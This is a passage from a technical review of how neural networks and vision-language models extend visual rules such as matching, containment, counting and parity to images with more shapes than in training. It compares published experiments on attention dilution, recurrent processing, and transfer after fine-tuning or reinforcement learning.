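With an advantage of a = 4, the target gets a weight of 0.93 among 5 items but only 0.53 among 50. To keep the weight at 0.93 among 50 items, the advantage would have to rise to about 6.5.

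This affects comparison in a particular way. Suppose one attention head looks for shape x and another for shape y, and each spreads its remaining weight evenly over the other items. The difference between their outputs is

(w − (1 − w)/(n − 1)) (x − y)

The factor in front falls from 0.91 with 5 items to 0.52 with 50, so two different shapes look only about half as different with 50 items as with 5. A network with a fixed threshold may then classify them as the same.

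Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that this dilution is unavoidable under fairly common conditions. If the scores stay within fixed bounds, every item's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of items, n, grows. A transformer's scores stay within such bounds if its input items come from a finite set, all its layers are continuous, and its softmax temperature (a number that divides the scores) is above zero.

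They also trained a small attention network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 percent with 16 items, 94.3 percent with 64 and 53.8 percent with 1,024. Adjusting the temperature to keep attention more concentrated raised accuracy with 1,024 items only to 57.7 percent. Dilution may therefore do little harm in sets of a few dozen shapes if the network has learned a large enough difference in scores.

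The number of patches in a vision transformer depends on the size of the canvas, not on the number of shapes, so extra shapes dilute attention only if their patches get higher attention scores than the background they replace. But doubling the canvas's width and height quadruples the number of patches, even if the added space is empty.

Veličković and colleagues list several ways to avoid the problem. Hard attention selects a single item, but large networks are difficult to train with it. Local attention considers only nearby items, so it helps little when comparing shapes in opposite corners. Attention whose weights don't have to sum to one avoids dilution, but it makes ranking items harder and, like a sum over pairs, can accumulate small errors.

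### Running out of slots or heads

A network can't compare a shape it has no room to represent. Suppose an object-slot model has seven slots, all available for shapes, and an image has nine shapes, two of which match. If the slots hold seven of the nine at random, they include both matching shapes in 21 of 36 cases, or 58 percent. In the other cases, the network will miss the match however good its comparisons are. Two shapes may also share a slot, which could make both unrecognisable.

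Adding slots at test time removes this limit but can create empty ones. If the network treats two empty slots as matching objects, it will report a match in every image that produces two or more empty slots. Say Eren and colleagues discard slots that attend to no meaningful part of the image. The later parts of their model then process one slot per object, up to the number of slots chosen in advance.

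The number of attention heads sets a different limit. If each head compares one pair, the PrediNet's 32 heads can cover all 28 pairs among eight shapes, but not all 36 among nine. This limit matters less if the heads can select likely matches using the whole image. A network can also reuse a few heads over several steps, as long as it stores which pairs it has compared and takes more steps for larger sets.

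### What containment requires

Containment doesn't have to involve checking every pair of shapes. Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, describe two ways to decide whether a point lies inside a closed curve:

- **Boundary crossing:** Draw a straight line from the point to the edge of the image and count how often it crosses the curve. The point is inside if the number is odd.
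- **Region filling:** Start at the edge of the image and colour neighbouring pixels, stopping at the curve. The pixels that remain uncoloured are inside.

Villalobos and colleagues showed that fairly small networks can carry out either procedure perfectly. Their convolutional network for boundary crossing needs more layers and filters for larger images. A recurrent network can do region filling on images of any size with a single 3 by 3 filter, because it can repeat the same local step as many times as necessary.

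Training usually didn't find these solutions. The researchers generated several families of curves, including spirals, and trained networks to label every pixel as inside or outside. The best networks were almost perfect on new curves from the same family but failed on other families. Training on two families instead of one didn't reliably help. The networks had learned features of particular curves, such as the gap at the centre of a spiral.

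Recurrent networks did much better when they trained on small images, which require fewer steps. After training on images 14 or 18 pixels wide, they labelled every pixel correctly in at least 80 percent of images 42 pixels wide, including images with families of curves that weren't in training. Inspection showed that they had learned to fill the outside region and stop at the curve. This is good evidence that a network can learn a local step from small images and repeat it in larger ones. But every image had only one closed curve, so the results don't show what happens with several shapes or nested shapes.

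The simplest boundary-crossing test, which counts all crossings together, fails when outlines are nested. A path leading out from a point inside two nested outlines crosses two boundaries, and the test wrongly classifies the point as outside because the total is even. The network has to count crossings separately for each outline, so it must track which outline each piece of boundary belongs to.

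More shapes can also make crossing errors more common, even without nesting. If the line passes through four other shapes on its way to the edge, it has eight extra crossings. Suppose the network detects each crossing with probability 0.98 and makes no other mistakes. The parity formula then gives an accuracy of 98 percent for one crossing and 85 percent for nine.

Region filling extends more easily to additional shapes when the task is only to detect whether any shape lies inside another. Colour spreading from the edge of the image reaches the outline of every outermost shape, so any outline it doesn't reach must be inside another shape. A single fill is therefore enough for any number of separate, closed shapes and any depth of nesting. The number of steps depends on the longest route the colour has to take, not on the number of pairs of shapes.

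That fill isn't enough to tell which shape contains which. If a large outline contains a medium one, which contains a small one, the colour reaches neither of the inner two. The network could continue the fill inward one layer at a time, or run a separate fill for each outline. Touching shapes cause another problem, because a ring of them can block the colour from a shape in the middle that isn't inside any of them.

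## What happens when networks are tested on more shapes?

How accurate a network is with more shapes depends mainly on the rule. Networks that change each object separately lose little accuracy when the number of objects doubles. Counting networks often give roughly the right number but not the exact one, and most networks that judge whether a number is odd or even do no better than chance. The main exception is a network that examines the image one small piece at a time and stayed accurate with up to twice as many switches as in training.

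A network tested on more shapes can fail because it misreads the image, or because it reads the image correctly but applies the rule wrongly. Several recent experiments help separate these errors, but almost all of them train each network on a single rule, so they provide little evidence about whether learning several rules would help.

### Changing each object separately

COGITAO, the grid task on which networks failed to combine known transformations, also has five settings that keep the transformation the same but change the grid or its objects. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained a separate network for each of five transformations: moving objects up, rotating them, mirroring them, cropping their top side and extending their outlines. In each, what happens to one object doesn't depend on the others, so none is an abstract visual rule. This makes them a useful baseline, because extra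 objects add work without making the rule harder.

The table gives the percentage of grids that each network got completely right, averaged over the five transformations. The first figure is for grids like those in training and the second is for the new kind.

| Training to test | Grid transformer | Looped transformer | LLaDA | ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 objects to 3 or 4 | 99.3 / 90.1 | 93.8 / 85.5 | 99.5 / 90.1 | 99.9 / 98.8 |
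| Grids 10 to 15 cells wide to 16 to 20 | 98.0 / 77.0 | 92.6 / 54.9 | 98.5 / 62.4 | 97.6 / 95.3 |
| Objects up to 5 cells wide to 6 to 10 | 85.0 / 26.6 | 92.0 / 27.2 | 82.4 / 26.8 | 97.6 / 27.1 |
| Symmetric, single-coloured objects to asymmetric, multicoloured ones | 86.9 / 19.0 | 86.8 / 37.5 | 81.3 / 32.0 | 76.4 / 25.0 |
| All four changes together | 95.0 / 0.2 | 80.7 / 8.9 | 70.0 / 10.1 | 99.3 / 1.9 |

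The grid transformer's accuracy fell by nine percentage points when the number of objects rose from one or two to three or four. Some loss is inevitable, since each extra object is another chance to make a mistake. But if the network's mistakes on each object were independent, its accuracy would fall only from 99.3 to about 98 percent, so the extra objects must also have made each one harder to handle. This effect varied by transformation. The network still moved objects up perfectly, but its accuracy at extending outlines fell from 97.8 to 73.9 percent.

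The ResNet lost only about one point. It applies the same small filters everywhere, and this version never shrinks the image, so it can process a fourth object exactly as it processed the first. The same property helped it on larger grids, where an ordinary transformer fell from 82.0 to 2.1 percent. The transformer's drop probably occurred because it learns a separate vector for each position, and the outer positions of the larger grids had held only padding during training.

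The networks did far worse with larger objects than with additional ones. Their accuracy on larger objects averaged about 27 percent but varied sharply by transformation. All four networks in the table still moved large objects up almost perfectly, yet they got almost no grids right when they had to rotate, mirror or crop them. Moving an object up shifts each cell by one, whatever the object's size, while rotating an object ten cells wide moves some of its cells further than in any training example.

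Four objects is still a small number, so these results can't show whether the networks could handle ten. The scores are also slightly inflated, because Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues again selected each network using validation data of the new kind. They also gave the task to large language models as text, with five examples containing one or two objects. Gemini 3 Pro correctly transformed 66 percent of grids with three or four objects when the prompt named the transformation and 78 percent when it used a code. They didn't run a matching test with one or two objects, so it is unclear how much the extra objects reduced accuracy.

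### Counting past the training range

Earlier counting networks mostly failed outside their training range. *Understanding the Ability of Deep Neural Networks to Count Connected Components* (2021) reported that a network counted a given number of objects well only when its training had included that number. In one experiment, the training images had 2 to 40 triangles and the test images had up to 100. Some networks that seemed better suited to the problem were never tested outside their training range. According to *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks* (2021), one of these is Sabathiel and colleagues' network, which counts by touching objects one at a time.

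Inexact counting can extend further. *Learning to Count without Annotations* (2023) trained a network on artificial collages with an average of 11 target objects, then tested it on photographs. The network underestimated the count in photographs with the most objects, and its relative error grew with the true number. The paper still concludes that the network's concept of number extends to much higher counts, reasoning that a network with such a concept should at least give higher estimates for images with more objects. But a network that measured the total area the objects covered could do that too.

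*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows more precisely where exact counting fails. It describes a model that had learned to count characters in text up to 99, but objects in images only up to 49. The model counted perfectly within both ranges, but its accuracy dropped almost to zero on images with more than 49 objects. Unfamiliar number words don't explain the drop, because the model used the words for 50 to 99 correctly when it counted characters.

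A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of features fitted to predict some quantity, could still recover the true count from the model's visual features, even for images with more than 100 objects. The failure therefore came when the model turned its features into an answer. One likely reason is that "fifty" was never the right answer to an image in training. The probe's success doesn't prove that the model counts, though, since the probe could rely on total ink if the objects are all about the same size.

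The model had learned two tasks that use the same rule, and one of them covered the larger numbers, but it did not carry that range over to images.

*Counting Circuits* (2026) reports a more gradual decline. It fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a pretrained vision-language model, on images of 1 to 10 objects and tested it on larger numbers.

| Objects in the test | Exactly right, before and after fine-tuning | Within one of the right answer, before and after |
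| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 to 20 | 35.0 / 48.2 percent | 80.0 / 93.5 percent |
| 21 to 30 | 10.4 / 18.3 percent | 32.4 / 52.8 percent |

Fine-tuning on small numbers clearly improved the model's counting of larger ones. But the model could already count somewhat beyond ten beforehand, presumably because its original training included images with more than ten objects. Numbers above ten were therefore missing only from the fine-tuning data, whereas the model that collapsed at 50 had never learned to give such an answer to an image.

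These scores also show that a good approximate count helps little with parity. With 11 to 20 objects, the fine-tuned model's count was exactly right 48.2 percent of the time and off by one 45.3 percent of the time. An error of one turns an even count odd or an odd count even, so judging parity from the model's count would give the right answer at most 55 percent of the time.

### Checking whether any pair breaks a rule

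Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, tested a rule about pairs alongside two rules about digits. They fine-tuned vision-language models separately on each of three tasks, with 10,000 training images per task and the rule stated in the prompt:

- judge whether all objects of the same shape also have the same colour
- judge whether the number of ones among several handwritten binary digits is odd
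- add two handwritten numbers

The training images contained three objects, three binary digits or two three-digit numbers. The test images increased this to five and then seven.

Chen and colleagues also built a system called VLC to separate errors in reading the image from errors in applying the rule. In VLC, the vision-language model only lists what is in the image, and a fixed logical program applies the rule to that list. The program cannot misapply the rule, so every wrong answer comes from a misreading. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the VLC rows, Qwen2.5-VL had extra training in listing the contents of images with three objects or three digits.

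| Task | System | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same shape, same colour | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | 100.0 | 64.3 | 57.8 |
| | Fine-tuned InternVL3.5 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 97.7 |
| | VLC | 100.0 | 99.2 | 97.4 |
| Odd number of ones | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | 99.8 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| | Fine-tuned InternVL3.5 | 99.9 | 47.9 | 53.6 |
| | VLC | 99.8 | 90.5 | 83.8 |
| Addition | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | 79.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
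| | Fine-tuned InternVL3.5 | 92.7 | 37.9 | 13.5 |
| | VLC | 86.5 | 68.3 | 53.1 |

The rule about shape and colour fails if any two objects share a shape but not a colour. It is therefore closely related to "some pair matches", and the number of pairs rises from 3 with three objects to 21 with seven. InternVL3.5 lost almost no accuracy, so a network can learn such a comparison from three objects and apply it to seven. Qwen2.5-VL had the same task and nearly the same accuracy in training, but with seven objects it scored below the 66.6 percent it had reached before fine-tuning.

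Misreading the images explains little of Qwen2.5-VL's problem, since the program reached 97.4 percent using what another copy of the same model had read. Qwen2.5-VL more likely learned a shortcut that works only in images with few objects. Three objects may all have different shapes, and then the rule holds automatically. With seven objects and only three possible shapes, at least five pairs must share a shape. It is unclear why one model learned a comparison that extended to more objects and the other did not.

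Misreadings also matter less for this rule than for many others. With seven objects, the model listed every object correctly in only 85.8 percent of images, but the program gave the right answer in 97.4 percent. If an image contains several pairs that break the rule, the program needs to find only one of them.

### Parity from three digits to seven

Neither fine-tuned model could judge parity with more digits than in training. The training data weaken this as evidence against networks in general. Three binary digits have only eight combinations, so a model can memorise the answer to each one without learning anything about odd and even numbers. Every training image also had exactly three digits, so nothing in training required a rule that works for different numbers of digits.

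Comparison with VLC suggests that, with seven digits, roughly a third of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL's loss came from misreading digits and two thirds from applying the rule wrongly. Perfect reading would give 100 percent, VLC's reading gave 83.8 percent, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 52.0 percent. The split is approximate because the two systems used differently trained copies of the model, which may not have read equally well.

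The model got worse at reading the digits themselves as the row grew. It read every digit correctly in 99.8 percent of images with three digits, 88.4 percent with five and 74.9 percent with seven. If its errors were independent, it misread fewer than one digit in a thousand in three-digit images and about one in 25 in seven-digit images. Predicting accuracy on longer rows from the three-digit error rate would therefore have given much too high a figure.

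Chen and colleagues also tested ViperGPT, in which a language model writes a program that calls an object detector and a vision-language model. The program for parity was correct, but with InternVL3.5 accuracy fell from 85.5 percent with three digits to 25.9 percent with seven. A score that far below 50 percent suggests a consistent error, such as missing a single "1" in most images, which would reverse the answer.

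### Judging parity one glimpse at a time

The switch task of Madan and colleagues gave networks a better chance to learn a general parity rule, because the number of switches in the training images varied from 2 to 10. Arrows between the randomly placed switches showed a route through the image.

At each step, Madan and colleagues' own network, FoveAgent-LSTM, receives two square crops centred on the same point, rather than the whole image at full detail. One crop is small and sharp. The other covers a larger area with the same small number of pixels, so it is more useful for finding the next switch than for reading it. A recurrent network, which updates a stored memory with the same weights at every step, combines the two crops with information from earlier steps. It then chooses where to look next, or stops and answers.

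FoveAgent-LSTM stayed accurate beyond the training range, both with more switches and at other resolutions. Madan and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which they fine-tuned on the full images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did well with up to 10 switches, but its accuracy dropped sharply with more. The scoring was stricter for FoveAgent-LSTM, because even a correct answer counted as wrong if FoveAgent-LSTM had skipped a switch.

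Both networks received much more help in training than correct answers alone. A program generated 50,000 routes that visited every switch, and FoveAgent-LSTM learned to imitate them. At each step it also received a label for whether the switch in view was pressed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B received a written description of the positions to visit, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Because the ablations (tests that remove or replace one part of a system) kept this kind of step-by-step help, the experiment shows that a network can learn to repeat a suitable procedure on larger sets after being shown how it works, but not that it would discover the procedure from images and answers alone.

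Madan and colleagues also tested commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a few examples in the prompt. The models' accuracy fell as the images became more complicated. They often missed switches or misread arrows, and in other cases they seemed to have the necessary information but still computed the wrong answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores are no longer a good guide to what the best systems can do.

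### Does the network need to see less?

One set of ablations kept the recurrent network and changed only its input. One version received the full image at every step, and another received both the full image and the sharp local crops. Both matched FoveAgent-LSTM within the training range and did much worse beyond it. The second version did worse even though it had all the local detail it needed. Having the full image as well apparently let it learn a shortcut that worked for up to 10 switches.

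Madan and colleagues found the same difference when they drew the switches as a single row of white and grey blocks ending in a black block, which left almost nothing to search for. A recurrent network that looked at the row piece by piece could judge much longer rows than those in training, while a network that saw the whole row could not. So the difficulty of locating scattered switches can't be the only reason networks with a full view fail.

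The recurrent network also remained accurate above the training range when it had to search for switches without a marked route. In this version, Madan and colleagues removed the arrows, let the network zoom in and out, and had it mark each visited switch with a black dot. With the dots, the network did not have to remember which switches it had already counted, and Madan and colleagues found that this aid made training much easier.

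A larger view can help the network find its way around the image. When Madan and colleagues varied the size and resolution of the blurred crop, intermediate values worked best. They scored each version on both accuracy and speed, dividing its accuracy by its average number of steps.

### When the order of the switches matters

Parity doesn't depend on the order in which a network visits the switches. To test a rule that does, Madan and colleagues used a task they call State Machine. The network keeps a number s, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and a direction b, which is +1 or −1. The switches change them as follows:

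- unpressed: s becomes s + b, wrapping around from 2 to 0 or from 0 to 2
- pressed: b becomes −b

Suppose s starts at 0 and b at +1. If the switches come in the order unpressed, pressed, unpressed, s goes up to 1 and back down to 0. If the order is pressed, unpressed, unpressed instead, s goes down to 2 and then to 1. A network therefore can't solve this task just by counting pressed and unpressed switches.

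The results resembled those for parity. FoveAgent-LSTM stayed accurate above 10 switches, but the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B got much worse. Madan and colleagues then gave several kinds of network the same sequence of local crops. Only the strictly recurrent networks extended the rule to more switches. A transformer failed, as did Mamba and xLSTM, which also keep a running memory but update it in a more restricted way.

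| What the network saw | How it combined the information | Task | Accuracy above the training range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp and blurred crops | Recurrent | Parity and State Machine | Stayed high |
| Full image | Recurrent | Parity | Fell |
| Full image and sharp crops | Recurrent | Parity | Fell |
| Local crops | Transformer, Mamba or xLSTM | State Machine | Fell |

Madan and colleagues conclude that local viewing and recurrence are each necessary, and together sufficient, for extending this kind of rule. The ablations are good evidence that both mattered in these experiments, but not that both are necessary in general. A network could also judge parity at any size, apart from reading errors, by finding every switch in the full image and passing the list to a program. The claim that local viewing and recurrence are sufficient depends on the step-by-step training.

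Madan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veerabadran and others in which recurrent networks that saw whole images, rather than local parts, did better than non-recurrent ones but lost accuracy sharply as the images grew.

Addition in Chen and colleagues' experiment also requires ordered steps, because each column can pass a carry to the next. Both fine-tuned models lost most of their accuracy when the numbers grew from three digits to five. Unlike parity and State Machine, though, this test also required answers longer than any in training. The sum of two three-digit numbers is at most 1,998, while two five-digit numbers can add up to almost 200,000. Some of the drop may therefore come from trouble writing longer answers rather than from failing to carry.

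### Finding one target among more objects

A network that sees the whole image can do better when the task is to find one object. As a control, Madan and colleagues asked networks whether a particular object was present, such as a red L among red Ts and green Ls. The training images had fewer than 10 distractors, and the test images had more, on a larger canvas. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B clearly outperformed FoveAgent-LSTM on this task. More distractors make the target harder to find, but the network doesn't have to update a running result for each one.

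Reading graphs combines both demands, because the network has to find the right graph among several and then list the curve's roots, the points where it crosses the horizontal axis. Madan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on images with up to six graphs and six roots. One version received only the full image, and the other also received sharp crops of the places it selected. The scores are in percent.

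| Test | Full image only | Full image and sharp crops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same range as training | 57.2 | 82.3 |
| 7 to 9 graphs | 50.1 | 77.2 |
| 7 to 10 roots | 32.6 | 67.1 |
| More graphs and more roots | 35.5 | 57.5 |

Extra roots hurt both versions more than extra graphs did, which fits the difference between finding one target and working through a list. The crops helped even within the training range, so many of the full-image version's errors were probably perceptual. However, the test is a fairly lenient measure of extrapolation, because the scoring formula measures only the share of reported roots that are correct. A network that reported six of ten roots, all correctly, would score 100 percent.

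Another rule with one target comes from robot control. In *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated three-fingered robot to move one of three cubes to a goal. Their network compared each cube and finger with the goal, added up the results and rescaled the total. It worked about as well with up to nine distractor cubes as with the original two, while a network based on attention failed completely once more than two cubes were added. When the researchers replaced the rescaling with an average, the network still learned the task but got worse as they added cubes. The networks received the objects' positions directly rather than from images, so this experiment tests only how they apply a rule.

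### What nobody has tested

No study seems to have trained one network on several abstract visual rules and then tested it on images with more shapes than in training. Even research on a single rule, identity, has mostly used images with exactly two objects, as in Tartaglini and colleagues and *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023). The shape-and-colour task is the closest substitute, but its objects come in only three shapes and three colours, so a model can compare the names of the shapes and colours without comparing outlines.

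No one seems to have directly tested containment with more shapes either. Villalobos and colleagues used only one curve per image. COGITAO can't be used for this test in its current form, because its generator doesn't let objects touch or lie inside one another in the input grids.

*Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) comes closer by testing one system on both unfamiliar rules and larger sets. The system learns to identify playing cards from labels for whole hands, and the tests include new types of hand and scenes with more cards. But the researchers supply the rules for the new hands, so the system doesn't have to transfer a rule it has learned. Pezzelle and colleagues tested jointly trained models on unfamiliar combinations of objects, but not on scenes with more objects than in training.

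A direct test could train one network on identity and containment with two to four shapes, and another on identity alone with the same total number of images. Both would then look for a matching pair among up to nine shapes. Joint training could plausibly reduce perceptual errors, because containment gives the network practice at telling neighbouring outlines apart, which matters more in a crowded image. It is less likely to help if the network's pooling dilutes a single match among the 36 pairs that nine shapes form, since practice at containment doesn't change how the network combines its comparisons.

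## Do vision-language models trained on many visual tasks transfer rules?

Vision-language models can transfer practised skills to some untrained visual tasks, occasionally with more than 90 percent accuracy. Transfer depends much on the training method. Reinforcement learning usually keeps or extends a model's existing abilities, while fine-tuning on worked answers can leave it unable to follow a new question. But these models had already learned from huge collections of images and text before the experiments, so an "untrained" rule is only one that the researchers left out of the further training.

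### How this setting differs

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a language model processes them together with the words of the question. These words specify the task, replacing the task token. A model trained to find the nearest shape can be asked about the farthest one, because its language model has already been trained on the word "farthest".

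Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked answers. If x is the image and question, and y₁ to y_T are the pieces of text in the answer, training minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model thus learns to reproduce a particular answer piece by piece, including any reasoning written before the result.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO or a close relative. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer i gets a score based on its reward rᵢ:

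Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, there is no right answer to make more likely, so the model learns nothing about the rule from that question. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already answers correctly some of the time.

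### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on images of two to six shapes. They trained models with three and seven billion weights on two tasks, with 4,000 examples of each. The models calculated areas from labelled dimensions in one task and found the shape nearest to a target on a grid in the other. The researchers then tested the models on problems that changed the question or combined the two skills. Each cell shows the percentage scores, with the smaller model's first.

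| Untrained task | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the shape with the largest area | 1.8 / 1.4 | 95.8 / 95.0 |
| Find the shape farthest from the target | 74.2 / 27.8 | 44.0 / 83.8 |
| Add the areas of the target and its nearest neighbour | 2.2 / 7.2 | 17.4 / 31.2 |
| Give the area of the target or the farthest shape, whichever is larger | 1.2 / 2.8 | 6.6 / 40.4 |

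The fine-tuned models scored below 2 percent on the largest-area task. Picking a shape at random would be right 29 percent of the time, if every number of shapes from two to six is equally common. The low score suggests that the models were still calculating areas as they had in training, much as the networks in COGITAO carried out a trained sequence instead of the requested one.

Always giving the nearest shape could also explain the larger model's 27.8 percent on the farthest-shape task. When an image has only two shapes, the one that isn't the target is both the nearest and the farthest, so a model that did this would score about 20 percent. This can't explain the smaller model's 74.2 percent, and it is unclear why that model adapted so much better.

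The models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 95 percent, which shows that they could follow the changed question. This is weaker evidence that they learned a new rule, because finding the largest shape takes only a rough comparison. The larger model scored only 74.6 percent on the area task it was trained on, which requires an exact number.

### Combining two practised skills

Before any further training, the two models scored 5.8 and 13.0 percent on adding the areas of the target and its neighbour. Fine-tuning on the separate skills lowered these scores, while reinforcement learning raised them, to 31.2 percent for the larger model. That model scored 74.6 percent on areas and 83.2 percent on nearest shapes, so it would have scored about 62 percent on the combination if its errors on the two skills were independent. Some of the shortfall may come from reading the images, which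 have to show both positions and dimensions.

When Li and colleagues gave the same information in text, the untrained models scored 49.4 and 46.4 percent on this combination. Reinforcement learning on text versions of the separate skills raised the scores to 93.0 and 81.2 percent, while fine-tuning reduced them to 0.6 and 2.2 percent. A low score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that a model never knew a rule.

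Skills practised in text also hardly carried over to images. After fine-tuning on text, both models found the nearest shape in at least 99 percent of text questions but in fewer than 5 percent of images. After reinforcement learning on text, they found it in 6.2 and 5.2 percent of images. However, text practice helped the smaller model learn from images afterwards. Its accuracy after reinforcement learning on images was 64.4 percent with text practice and 49.6 percent without it.

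Li and colleagues improved results on the combined tasks by making the model describe the image before reasoning and by rewarding correct intermediate steps. Together, these changes raised the larger model's score from 31.2 to 52.8 percent on the first combined task and from 40.4 to 52.8 percent on the second. On the first task, the model scored 28.0 percent with the description alone and 39.6 percent with the intermediate rewards alone, so the description helped only when combined with the rewards.

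### From simple problems to hard ones

Park, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on easy versions of three tasks and tested them on harder versions:

- **Table readout:** read the numbers along a highlighted path.
- **Grid navigation:** collect objects and avoid obstacles on the way to a goal.
- **Visual analogy:** work out a relation from two example rows and choose one of four pictures to complete a third row.

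Visual analogy is the task closest to an abstract visual rule. In the easy puzzles, the same attribute, such as shape type, varies in every row. In the hard ones, the varying attribute differs between rows, and the puzzles use relation-attribute pairs that are missing from the easy training set.

Training only on easy problems never gave more than 25 percent accuracy on the hard ones. Park and colleagues then added hard problems in text form, while still showing only easy problems as images. Accuracy on hard images rose to 64 percent for table readout, 92 percent for grid navigation and 35 percent for visual analogy. Adding a first stage in which the model learned to convert easy images into text raised the scores to 76, 96 and 56 percent.

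These models had already practised the hard rules in text, so the result shows transfer between text and images more than transfer to a new rule. The result also depended on written reasoning in the main training stage. Without it, accuracy on hard analogies fell to between 0 and 4 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The models were applying the procedure for easy puzzles to the hard ones.

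When Park and colleagues trained one model on all three tasks, it improved at table readout and grid navigation but not at visual analogy. They describe the effect on analogy as harmful in one place and as no change or a slight decline in another, so the harm was probably small. They suggest that the first two tasks helped each other because both involve tracking a position and checking neighbouring cells. Similarly, in joint training from scratch, closely related tasks helped most.

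### Which mixtures carry over?

Larger studies have compared training on one kind of task with training on a mixture. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) divided 600,000 visual questions equally among six categories, such as charts, spatial problems, and a group that combines locating, counting and searching. They trained models with reinforcement learning on either 100,000 questions from one category or 100,000 drawn from all six. Because the totals were equal, extra images could not explain any advantage of the mixture.

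Training on a single category often made a model worse at others. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on charts, science or spatial problems lowered its scores on locating, counting and searching by 3 to 4 points. But training on spatial problems also raised its science and mathematics scores by 3.5 points, and raised those of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B by 6.6 points. Training on the mixture of categories improved both models in every category, by 0.3 to 5.2 points.

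The mixture included all six categories, so these gains don't show transfer to an untrained one. In another, more relevant experiment, Sarch and colleagues left questions about knowledge and recognition out of a mixture. The model's score in that category still rose by 1.9 points, compared with 1.8 when they included those questions. Training on the other categories was therefore enough to produce the gain, although knowledge and recognition dep
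end more on identifying things than on relations between shapes. Leaving those questions out also reduced the gain on charts from 8.6 to 6.4 points.

Some of the harm from narrow training comes from changes in how the model answers, so a model may score lower even if its visual skills are intact. After training on spatial problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote almost 2,000 words of reasoning per question, compared with 76 after training on knowledge and recognition. Training without captions or open-ended questions also made models give very short answers where a full description was needed.

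Sarch and colleagues also compared training methods on the full mixture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 52.4 percent before training, 52.8 after fine-tuning and 57.2 after reinforcement learning. The comparison favours reinforcement learning because the fine-tuned model learned to answer without writing reasoning first.

In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested more specific skills with 520 programs that generate visual problems. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-4B on one of five groups of programs, or on all five. The table gives percentage scores on outside benchmarks, including PuzzleVQA, which tests abstract patterns, and LogicVista, which tests logic.

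| Training group | Average of all benchmark scores | PuzzleVQA | LogicVista |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6 | 72.4 | 57.1 |
| Mathematics | 54.4 | 70.5 | 59.5 |
| Spatial | 53.8 | 71.9 | 59.1 |
| Counting | 54.0 | 69.9 | 59.3 |
| Patterns and logic | 52.8 | 71.5 | 56.4 |
| Diagrams | 54.6 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| All five | 55.2 | 73.3 | 59.7 |

Training on patterns and logic raised the average least and slightly lowered scores on PuzzleVQA and LogicVista. All five specialised models did worse on PuzzleVQA than the starting model, while the model trained on everything did slightly better. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that practising one group of abstract puzzles makes a model better at abstract puzzles in general.

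Some transfers between groups looked much larger. Training on mathematics raised accuracy on mazes by 20 points, and training on spatial problems raised accuracy on angles and lengths by 12.6 points. But Yang and colleagues chose these gains as representative examples, and the maze scores are consistent with a test of only 30 mazes, where 20 points would be six mazes. They conclude that skills transfer when two tasks require the same ability, even if the images look different. That is plausible, but they mostly identified the shared ability after seeing which scores improved. Predicting the transfers in advance would test the explanation better.

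### Practising relational questions

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between questions about the same kind of image, a coordinate grid with labelled points. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on questions such as "Which labelled point is lowest?" and "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" The training images had 8 or 12 points, and the main test images had 20.

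| Question about the x-coordinate of | In training? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lowest point | Yes | 42.5 percent | 87.5 percent |
| A named point | No | 62.0 percent | 95.0 percent |
| A named point marked with an arrow | No | 61.0 percent | 89.0 percent |

The questions left out of training require only part of what the training questions do. For example, one training question asks for the coordinate of the lowest point, so a model has to find that point and then read its position. But learning the full task didn't guarantee success on its parts, because networks trained on CVR's composed rules did worse on the elementary ones.

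Ye and colleagues also tested the opposite direction. They trained models to identify the lowest point and, separately, to read the coordinate of a named point. When asked for the lowest point's coordinate, these models scored 4.2 points lower than models trained on that question, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that a model can combine two practised skills, at least when one step produces a name that the next step can use.

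The gains also held with more points than in training, but the training questions used the same relations, such as "lowest", so this doesn't test whether learning several different relations helps with larger sets. Errors matter less when finding an extreme point than when finding one matching pair among all possible pairs.

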